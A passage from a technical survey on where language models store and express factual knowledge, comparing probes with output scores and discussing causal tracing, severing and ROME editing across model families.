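| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

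Two correct and four wrong answers make eight correct-wrong pairs. By plain probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, which gives 3/8. Length normalization moves "BMW Group" ahead of "Volvo", which lowers the score to 2/8. When the model has to verify each answer, "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo" ranks above two. The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" does not count.

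The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones. But its highest score is 0.465, so as a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 it would reject every answer. This doesn't affect $K$, which depends only on the order of the scores.

### An uneven gap in three models

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. These relations have one clear answer that is hard to guess. The study excluded capital cities, which are easier to guess because there are only about 200 of them.

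For each question, the model gave one answer by always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding) and 1,000 more by random sampling. The correct answer from the dataset was missing for 64% of questions on average, and the researchers added it in those cases. A different language model marked every answer right or wrong, with an estimated accuracy above 99%. A linear probe computed the internal score from the hidden state after the question and a proposed answer.

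The probe gave a higher average $K$ than any of the three output scores for every model and every relation. On average it exceeded the best output score by 40%, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The best output score was always the probability of "True", and in Llama the other two were much further behind the probe. Asking a model to check an answer can therefore recover from its output some of what ordinary generation misses.

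For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Sampling more answers would help little with these questions.

Output scores would still rank the models correctly if the gap were 40% for every model, but with gaps this uneven, they may not. For example, if the best output score gave a $K$ of 0.60 for Llama and 0.50 for Gemma, the reported gaps would put the probe's values at 0.68 and 0.79, reversing the order. The order would reverse whenever Llama led Gemma in output $K$ by less than about 38%.

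The study also reports how often each method put a correct answer first, and here the order of the models does change.

| How the answer is chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
| Most probable of the 1,000 samples | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| Probe's choice among the samples | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Probe's choice, with the correct answer added if missing | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% |

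Gemma drops from first to last. Its initial lead over Llama is too small to mean much, but the change relative to Mistral is large, from 3.9 points ahead to 6.3 points behind.

Gemma gains the least from the probe in this table, although it had the largest gap when measured by $K$. The two measures can disagree because $K$ counts every pair, while accuracy counts only the top-ranked answer. $K$ is also hard to compare between models because each model is tested on wrong answers it generated itself, and less tempting wrong answers make the test easier. Scoring all three models on one shared list of answers would fix this. Until then, the study is good evidence that output scores can rank models wrongly, but not that the probe ranks them correctly.

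### What the other logits contain

The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but Gekhman and colleagues tried three. All three use only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer or the verdict. The probabilities of other tokens may also contain useful information. Since there are far more tokens than dimensions, the full set of logits is normally enough to reconstruct the normalized final state. A classifier trained on all the logits would count as an output score and could use nearly everything in that state.

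*What do your logits know?*, from researchers at Apple, measures how much information remains as one sees less of the model. It asks three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to say in one word whether an image contains a certain object. It then uses linear probes to try to recover other details of the image from the hidden states, tuned-lens readings or final logits. The images are either computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple shapes or photographs from a standard collection. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B.

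| What the probe can use | Colour of the object (8 options) | Shape of the object (3 options) | Whether a photo includes a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 12% | 33% | 50% |
| Best hidden state | 85% | 100% | 94% |
| Tuned-lens logits for two tokens at every layer | 62% | 93% | 75% |
| Final logits for two tokens | 14% | 37% | 50% |
| As many final logits as in the tuned-lens row | 85% | 98% | 73% |
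| Largest set of final logits tested | 85% | 100% | 92% |
| The same set, with only the top 20 visible each time | 48% | 64% | 58% |

The logits for "Yes" and "No" contain almost no information about these details. With two logits for each layer (at most 82 numbers), the final output is as informative about colour as the best hidden state. In the other two models, it comes within three percentage points. The tuned-lens readings may contain more information than the table suggests, since a small nonlinear probe raised the figure in the last column from 75% to 90%.

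The row with only the top 20 logits imitates what many commercial services return. Even with this limited output, probes trained on as few as 100 queries still did better than chance, and accuracy kept improving until about 5,000 queries.

These details come from the image, and the question often mentions the object's colour, so the experiment doesn't show that logits reveal facts stored in the weights. Details that the question left out were also recoverable, but less accurately. Still, the results show that a score for one answer can miss information in the rest of the output. Training a classifier on the logits, as Gekhman and colleagues did on the hidden states, might close part of the 40% gap.

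### Letter counts that fade in the last layers

A model may also compute an answer in its early layers and then suppress it in later ones. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* studies this with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". On 10,000 prompts with correct answers of 1, 2 or 3, models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, and Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly.

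Linear probes did much better, recovering the right count at the last token of the word more than 80% of the time at most layers, including on prompts where the model's own answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information seems not to reach that position.

The study then used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the correct one. The last layer raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. Larger and instruction-tuned versions showed a similar pattern. The study concludes that a few late components, mostly MLPs, suppress the correct count.

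This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The curves average about 100 prompts, all of which the model answered wrongly, so the wrong answer had to be ahead at the last layer. The gap can also grow without any suppression. For example, if the probability of the wrong count rises from 0.02 to 0.50 in the last layers while that of the correct count rises from 0.01 to 0.30, the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.20 even though the correct answer has become thirty times more probable. The plots should therefore show the probability of the correct answer separately and include the same curves for prompts that the model answered correctly.

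Some better evidence for suppression comes from copying the output of one late attention head from a run on the original prompt into a run on an altered prompt. This moved the model away from the original answer instead of towards it. An output score could not distinguish a model that suppresses the count from one that never had it.

### How much of the result comes from the probe

All these findings depend on classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the classifier may supply some of the ability that appears to be in the model. For letter counts, the hidden state might contain only the word's spelling, and the classifier might do the counting.

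The study did not train probes on random labels, a common control for memorization, on the grounds that no word appears in both the training and test data. This rules out memorizing whole words, but "nation" could be in one set and "distribution" in the other, and a probe that learns what the ending "tion" contributes would partly succeed on both. Long words also tend to contain more of any letter, so a probe could benefit from tracking word length. Testing the probe for "i" when the prompt asks about "t" would show whether the model counts the letter in question or just represents the spelling.

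Gekhman and colleagues took more precautions. They removed training questions that also appeared in the test set. For questions about marriages, they made sure that no one asked about in training was an answer in the test. They trained the probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each with one right and one wrong answer. A probe trained on a mixture of known and unknown facts might learn to detect whether the model is confident, which does not help it choose between two answers to the same question. The wrong answers came from the model itself, so the probe could not succeed just by rejecting improbable answers. Halving the training data to 1,000 questions made little difference.

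Predicting whether a model's answer is right is easier than finding the right answer, because a classifier can do well by recognizing hard questions. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on the internal activations of six models and predicted the correctness of their answers with about 75% accuracy. That figure can look more impressive than it is, since always guessing the more common outcome on trivia questions was already right between 57% and 74% of the time, depending on the model. Asking Llama 3 8B to rate its confidence in its answers gave 78.9% accuracy, slightly above the 78.2% from logit-lens features, though the internal features had a clearer advantage in most of the other models.

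The text of an answer can also reveal whether it is correct. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models write conclusions to logical arguments. Ten simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness as well as probes or better. For a model with 4 billion parameters, these features beat the probes by 12 to 13 percentage points, because its mistakes were often unfinished sentences. The short names in *Inside-Out* offer fewer such clues, but training the same classifier on the answers without the questions could show how much of its accuracy remains.

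*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) makes a similar correction in a study of 50 models that judge which of two answers is better. On examples designed to mislead them, 72% of the judges did worse than chance, while probes on the residual stream scored 0.846. Removing the influence of nine surface features, including length and formatting, lowered the probes' score to 0.686, compared with 0.507 for shuffled labels. Slightly more than half of the probes' advantage over chance therefore remained after the correction.

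A further check is whether predicting a model's correctness requires that model's own states. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes on those states with probes on other models' states. If the other models' states work equally well, the probe may be detecting the question's difficulty or another model's knowledge of the answer. The paper cites earlier work in which predictors trained on several models' past answers did about as well as probes made for one model.

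None of these controls shows that the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Inside-Out*, using the probe to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by about 12% relative to greedy decoding, so the information is useful for selecting answers. The model itself might still not use it, as with the unused coordinate in the third model above. Testing this would require changing the direction that the probe reads and checking whether "Volvo Buses" becomes more or less probable.

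### A wrong threshold and a right ranking

Villuri and colleagues also argue that most "hidden" knowledge is in the output logits and that models express it badly because of a misplaced threshold. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time.

The model's answer depends on the margin, the logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO". Suppose the margins are 5 and 4 for two valid conclusions and 3 and 2 for two invalid ones. All four are positive, so the model outputs "YES" every time, although both valid conclusions have higher margins than both invalid ones. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3.5 would make all four answers correct. Villuri and colleagues fitted one such threshold and tested it on types of argument they had not used for fitting.

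The table compares the AUC of the margin with that of a linear probe. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
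| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

A one-number correction makes up most of the smallest model's shortfall. The largest model instead scored low because 113 of its answers contained neither "YES" nor "NO". The probe keeps a small advantage throughout, and it was right on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model judged wrongly.

Some of the probe's success again came from the wording of the conclusions, since a probe on states from a run without the premises still reached 0.817. To exclude such clues, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked about its final position. With two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587, a larger gap than in the logic task. With four to six moves, both were close to chance. The claim that most of the information is in the margin therefore holds for the logic task but is less clear for the grid task.

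A misplaced threshold can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because $K$ has no threshold. Subtracting the same amount from all six verification scores for the Volvo B58 would leave $K$ at 5/8. The 40% gap is a difference in ranking, and Villuri and colleagues found only small differences in ranking in their logic task. The two studies may disagree because *Inside-Out* tests facts stored in the weights, while the logic task tests conclusions from premises in the prompt. *Inside-Out* also draws its wrong answers from the model's own mistakes, which makes it especially hard to rank the correct answers above them by output probability.

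### Better prompts and more reasoning

Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question, although their definition averages over many, and they did not try to optimize their instructions. They acknowledge that a carefully written prompt might do significantly better. Villuri and colleagues found that adding four worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 50% to about 82%. The examples corrected the threshold but left most of the gap in ranking between the margin and the probe. The margin's AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, while the probe reached 0.964 without examples.

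*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of context on much larger models, using only their answers. It uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model "encodes" a fact if it usually gives the right answer when given the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. It "knows" the fact if it usually answers four separate questions correctly, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

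Apparently hidden knowledge found by a probe may therefore just need a better prompt. But the size of the gap between encoded and known facts depends partly on how the two are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two encoding tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly would pass all four only 41% of the time.

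*Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that reasoning also raises the chance of getting at least one correct answer in up to 100 attempts. This held for every model and dataset tested, and less capable models gained more. Some of the answers that never appeared in 1,000 direct attempts might therefore appear after reasoning. But reasoning gives the model new text to work from and changes its hidden states, so these gains don't make the original output scores any better. A fair test would compare the probe with the output scores after the same reasoning.

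A model that reasons may also infer an answer it never stored. A probe's correct answer may not reflect stored knowledge either, since a probe that picks "Volvo Buses" may depend partly on the word "Volvo" in the question. *LUMOS* (2026) criticizes studies of both outputs and internal states for rarely checking what the model saw in training. Sindlinger and colleagues did check this for output scores, by removing the sentences that supported a fact and retraining the model. Running a probe on both models would show whether its correct rankings also survive the removal.

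## Finding the layers that supply a fact by intervention

Early and Late have identical outputs, but they respond differently when a researcher removes what one layer adds to the residual stream. Removing layer 3's contribution stops Early from predicting "Kampala" but doesn't affect Late, whose third layer adds nothing. Late stops predicting "Kampala" when layer 12's contribution is removed, a change that doesn't affect Early. The researcher still measures only the final probability of "Kampala", but the result now depends on where each model supplies the fact, because the researcher chooses which part to change.

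In these experiments, the model's own later layers process the altered state, so researchers don't need to project intermediate states onto the vocabulary or know what coordinates the model uses. They can therefore apply the same procedure to very different architectures. For example, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) looks for the states that matter for factual recall in Mamba, a model without attention, then compares editing facts in Mamba with editing them in Pythia, a transformer.

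### Corrupting the subject and restoring one state

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known method. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researcher saves all the hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model usually loses the answer.
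3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher replaces the state at one position $i$ and one layer $\ell$ with the saved clean state. The model then continues as usual.

Let $P(o)$, $P_*(o)$ and $P_{*,i,\ell}(o)$ be the final probabilities of the right answer $o$ in the three runs. The total effect is the probability lost to the noise, and the indirect effect is the part that one restored state brings back:

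$$\mathrm{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE}_{i,\ell} = P_{*,i,\ell}(o) - P_*(o)$$

Suppose "Kampala" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run, and 0.45 after restoring one state. The total effect is 0.70 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so restoring this state recovers half of the lost probability. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses this fraction instead of the raw indirect effect. The fraction is better for comparing models because an indirect effect of 0.05 is half of a total effect of 0.10 but only a tenth of a total effect of 0.50.

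A large indirect effect shows that restoring a state is enough to bring the answer back once the later layers have processed it, but the state need not contain the answer. For example, if "Uganda" is a single token, restoring its embedding undoes the corruption completely and gives the largest possible effect, even though no layer has yet retrieved any facts about Uganda.

The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues used three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings, and found that noise of one standard deviation did too little damage for them to measure recovery. Other studies don't always use the same setting. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues report a noise level of 0.025, while Hase and colleagues report 0.094.

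### The account from GPT models

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single state had a strong effect at the last position in the late layers, as expected, since the prediction comes from there. It also had a strong effect at the last token of the subject, where the average effect peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15. Choosing the best layer separately for each prompt raised the probability by about 11 points, so the peak layer varies between facts.

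Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. Their results for these blocks therefore describe bands of layers. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, in a band centred on layer 17, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last position.

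The researchers also tested whether a restored state works through the MLPs above it. In this test, called severing, they restored a clean state at the subject but held the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept it. They found no such difference when they severed attention instead. They inferred that middle-layer MLPs retrieve properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position.

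Some cases differ from the averages. For a question about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was mainly "Madame", which suggests that the model guessed from a French title. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, warn that a model may make similar guesses, such as completing "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish. A sample of correct answers can therefore mix recall with guessing, and tracing will locate whichever process the model used.

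Geva and colleagues refined this account in 2023, proposing that early MLPs enrich the subject's state and later attention extracts the answer from it. To test whether extraction depends on enrichment, they gave later attention blocks the subject's state from an early layer. Attention then produced the answer up to 50% less often. Using early states for the other words caused a smaller drop, so those words seem to need less processing. However, blocking attention may miss information that has already moved between positions at layers outside the blocked range.

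Early results suggested that models differ. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, Meng and colleagues saw a larger role for attention in the first layers at the last subject token. They suggested that attention might store more facts in these models. They also offered the simpler explanation that both models have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, so they may have to combine the parts of a name within a layer or two.

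### Seventeen models from four families

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, made the broadest comparison of this kind. They tested 17 decoder-only models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters: four sizes of GPT-2, GPT-J, three LLaMA 3 models, five Qwen2.5 models and four DeepSeek-R1 distilled models. For each model, they used 100 CounterFact statements that it completed correctly and concentrated on the last subject token.

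The restoration experiment followed Meng and colleagues. In GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLPs had the largest indirect effects, while in Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model of the same size, the early attention blocks stood out. Results for the other sizes were less clear. Both attention and MLPs contributed in the Qwen family, and early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large.

The severing experiment seemed to contradict this. Choe and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the indirect effects were. The coefficient is zero when all layers contribute equally and approaches one when a single layer accounts for the whole effect. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, attention's contribution was concentrated in the fourth layer. They then severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated in each model and measured how much the average indirect effect fell.

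| Model | Fall after severing MLPs | Fall after severing attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen (1.5B) | 84% | 0% |

By this measure, MLPs dominate in all four models, and GPT-2 XL depends on attention more than Qwen does.

Choe and colleagues used a third experiment to decide between the two results. They set the output of either attention or the MLPs to zero at the last subject token, in five consecutive layers at a time. They then measured the "objects rate", the share of the top 50 tokens that were related to the subject. Geva and colleagues had used the same kind of measure, but Choe and colleagues also counted words close in meaning to those in the Wikipedia paragraphs. A separate language model scored the closeness, with a threshold of 0.7, where identical words score 1. Zeroing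 early MLPs lowered the rate substantially in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, zeroing early attention also lowered it substantially. The paper presents these results only as curves, without numerical values, so the size of the drops can't be compared with the percentages above.

### Why restoration and severing disagree

Restoring a component shows whether it is enough to recover the answer, while removing it shows whether the answer depends on it. Suppose two layers can each supply "Kampala", whose output probability is 0.8 in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run.

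| How the layers supply the answer | Probability after restoring one layer in the corrupted run | Probability after removing one layer in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both layers are needed | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first case, each layer looks decisive when restored and irrelevant when removed. Choe and colleagues explain their conflicting results in roughly this way. When they block attention at one layer, the information can still arrive by another route, whereas an MLP processes each token separately and has no such alternative. They therefore trust the knockout, which blocks five layers completely, and conclude that early attention stores a substantial part of Qwen's facts.

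Another explanation fits all three experiments without assuming that attention stores any facts. Early attention at "Needle" may bring in "Space" so that the MLPs can look up the complete name. Restoring the attention outputs then gives the MLPs the uncorrupted name. Severing attention has little effect because the restored state already contains the name. Knocking out attention from the start prevents the model from combining "Space" with "Needle", so fewer related words appear.

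Choe and colleagues tested part of this explanation by repeating the restoration experiment with 100 statements whose subjects were single tokens. Early attention still had a stronger effect in the two Qwen-based models than in the GPT models, so joining the pieces of a name can't be the whole explanation. But because a token can attend to itself, the clean attention output for "Uganda" carries information about "Uganda", and restoring it puts some of that information back into a noisy state. It is therefore unclear whether attention supplies the fact or just the identity of the subject. Searching the attention-head weights in Qwen's early layers for mappings from subjects to answers, as Geva and colleagues did in GPT-2, would test storage more directly.

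The knockout also has problems as a tiebreaker. The objects rate counts words related to the subject, so it can fall while the probability of the right answer stays the same. Knocking out five layers also removes a much larger share of some models than of others, since five layers are 31% of LLaMA-3.2-1B, 18% of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 10% of GPT-2 XL.

### Architecture or family?

Choe and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture can lead to fundamentally different recall mechanisms. Their data support a difference between model families, but do not yet show that architecture causes it.

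The DeepSeek model in the main comparison is a Qwen model that its developers trained further to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation, so it isn't an independent case. Of the 17 models, eight have Qwen2.5 as their base and four have LLaMA 3. The distilled models mostly behave like their base models, which suggests that distillation doesn't change where recall happens. But a distilled model inherits both the architecture and the pretraining of its base, so comparing the two can't show whether architecture or pretraining determines the location.

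The paper looks for a design feature that could explain the pattern. In the table, "grouped-query" means that several attention heads share some of their computations.

| Model | MLP width | Attention heads in all layers | Attention type | Vocabulary | Main early site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1,200 | Multi-head | 50,257 | MLP |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 512 | Grouped-query | 128,256 | MLP |
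| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 1,024 | Grouped-query | 128,256 | MLP |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8,960 | 336 | Grouped-query | 151,936 | Attention |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13,824 | 1,920 | Grouped-query | 152,064 | Attention |

The MLP widths of the Qwen models lie between those of the LLaMA models. The model with the fewest attention heads and the model with the most are both Qwen models, and the two families use the same type of attention. Of the factors compared, only vocabulary size separates the two families. Anything else specific to Qwen would also separate them, including its training data, which the comparison doesn't cover. Choe and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains the difference and that training probably plays a part.

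There are also exceptions within families. In the knockout experiment, LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention and LLaMA-3.1-8B on early MLPs. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching, a faster, gradient-based approximation of restoration, and found that both attention and MLPs in early layers were active at the subject in every language model tested. The contrast between model families may therefore be a matter of degree. The paper also tested LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model. When the subject came from an image, the early site was inactive, although the underlying language model used it for text. So where a model recalls a fact can change with its input and training, even when the language model's design stays the same.

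A proper test would train several designs on the same text and one design on several texts. Christoph and colleagues already have models with the GPT-2 and Llama designs trained on identical Wikipedia text, but they compared these models only by output scores. Tracing those models and adding the Qwen design would be a good start.

### Does tracing predict where edits work?

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should change the fact. Meng and colleagues developed an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), partly to test this. It treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that maps a key $k_*$, which identifies the subject, to a value $v_*$, the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first finds a value that produces "Paris" and then changes the matrix:

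$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, which summarizes the keys found in ordinary text, limits the disturbance to other facts. ROME worked well at the layers that tracing had, on average, suggested, which seemed to confirm that the facts were located there.

Hase and colleagues tested, fact by fact, whether tracing locates where knowledge is stored. If it did, edits should have worked better at layers where the edited fact had a large tracing effect. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood, separately at nine layers. Their rewrite score measures how much an edit raises the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores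 0.97 divided by 0.98, or about 0.99.

A larger tracing effect at a layer did not predict a more successful edit there. At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside the layers that editing methods normally change.

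These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. That can't be the whole reason, because the result held for other editing methods and tasks where the choice of layer explained much less. In these experiments, which included erasing and strengthening facts, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, the same situation as in the corrupted run.

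Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which states carry information during a run, while editing shows where a change can override that information. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. If so, a successful edit at layer 6 is not evidence that the fact was originally stored there.

### Later work on the mismatch

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It searched LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject for the model to produce a given attribute. These sets often skipped layers, and different sets worked for the same fact. If several routes lead to an answer, tracing may have no single layer to find, and editing one route could override the others.

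The wording of the prompt also affects the result. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16, 12 or 20 with three prompts about the Eiffel Tower, and "Seattle" to layer 18 or 14 with two about the Space Needle. Five prompts about two facts are only an illustration, but shifts this large would make it hard to choose one layer to edit.

Tracing and editing results match more closely in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the layers where tracing effects were largest with those where edits worked best. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well in many layers with small tracing effects. In both models, tracing agreed closely with two other ways of locating recall, so a tracing error is unlikely to explain the mismatch in Dream. The paper compares layers rather than individual facts,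 so the match in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues.

Another response is to look for units smaller than layers. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons to edit and reports better results than methods that rely on causal tracing, with some loss of fluency. This suggests that finer localization can help with editing, but it is weaker evidence about where facts are stored, because an edit can succeed somewhere other than where the fact is stored.

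Edits may also be less complete than they look. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with ROME, which succeeded every time on the original prompts. When they put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the prompt, the model returned to that answer in 55% of cases. They chose prompts that provoke this, and the model may sometimes just be copying the old answer from the summary. Still, an edit that context can undo so easily is poor evidence that the original association is gone.

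### When a lens and an intervention name different layers

A lens identifies the layer at which a word becomes readable, while an intervention identifies the states and components that affect the output. Experiments on GPT-2 XL show that the results can differ widely.

| What the experiment finds | Position | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden state with the largest effect at the subject, when restored | Last subject token | 15 |
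| The ten MLP outputs with the largest effect, when restored | Last subject token | Centred on 17 |
| The ten attention outputs with the largest effect, when restored | Last position | Centred on 32 |
| Attention heads whose weights link subjects to answers | Not tied to a position | Mostly 24 to 45 |

Restoring the subject's state at layer 15 can recover much of the answer's probability, but a lens applied to that state would probably not show the answer near the top. Geva and colleagues found that the answer ranked only about 1,000th at the subject, even at the later layers where attention extracts it. Restoring the state works because the later layers still process it. A lens can also show a word that no later layer uses.

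Xie and colleagues used both intervention and the logit lens on edited models. When given a misleading context, the model returned to its old answer. They copied hidden states from that run into a run without the context. At the last subject token, copying changed the output mainly when the states came from earlier layers. However, the logit lens ranked the old answer below the new one at that token in all of those layers. Someone using only the lens might have concluded that the subject's state played no part in the return to the old answer. Together with other readings, the results suggest that the misleading context weakens the new answer at the subject, while later attention blocks bring in the old one.

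In other cases, the two methods point to similar layers. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J answers questions with an unstated step, such as the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso is a citizen. With the logit lens at the last position, the unstated subject ("Spain") peaked at layers 15 to 17 and the answer ("Madrid") at layers 21 to 24. Removing the unstated subject from the hidden state lowered the answer's final probability most when done at layers 17 to 19.

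That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the intervention depended on the unembedding. The researchers looked for a change to the state that would lower the logits for "Spain" without changing the others, so their test relies on the same assumption as the lens, that intermediate and final states share coordinates. In a second test, they made the same change to each MLP's output and found the strongest effects at layers 17 to 21. But they measured the answer's probability in a projection of that MLP's output, so this result doesn't show an effect on the model's final prediction.

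The study also shows that the layer supplying a fact depends on how the prompt is worded. When the prompt named Spain, removing "Spain" at the last position had little effect on the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-J retrieves the capital in shallow MLPs at the subject when the prompt names the country, and in deeper MLPs at the last position when the model must first infer the country.
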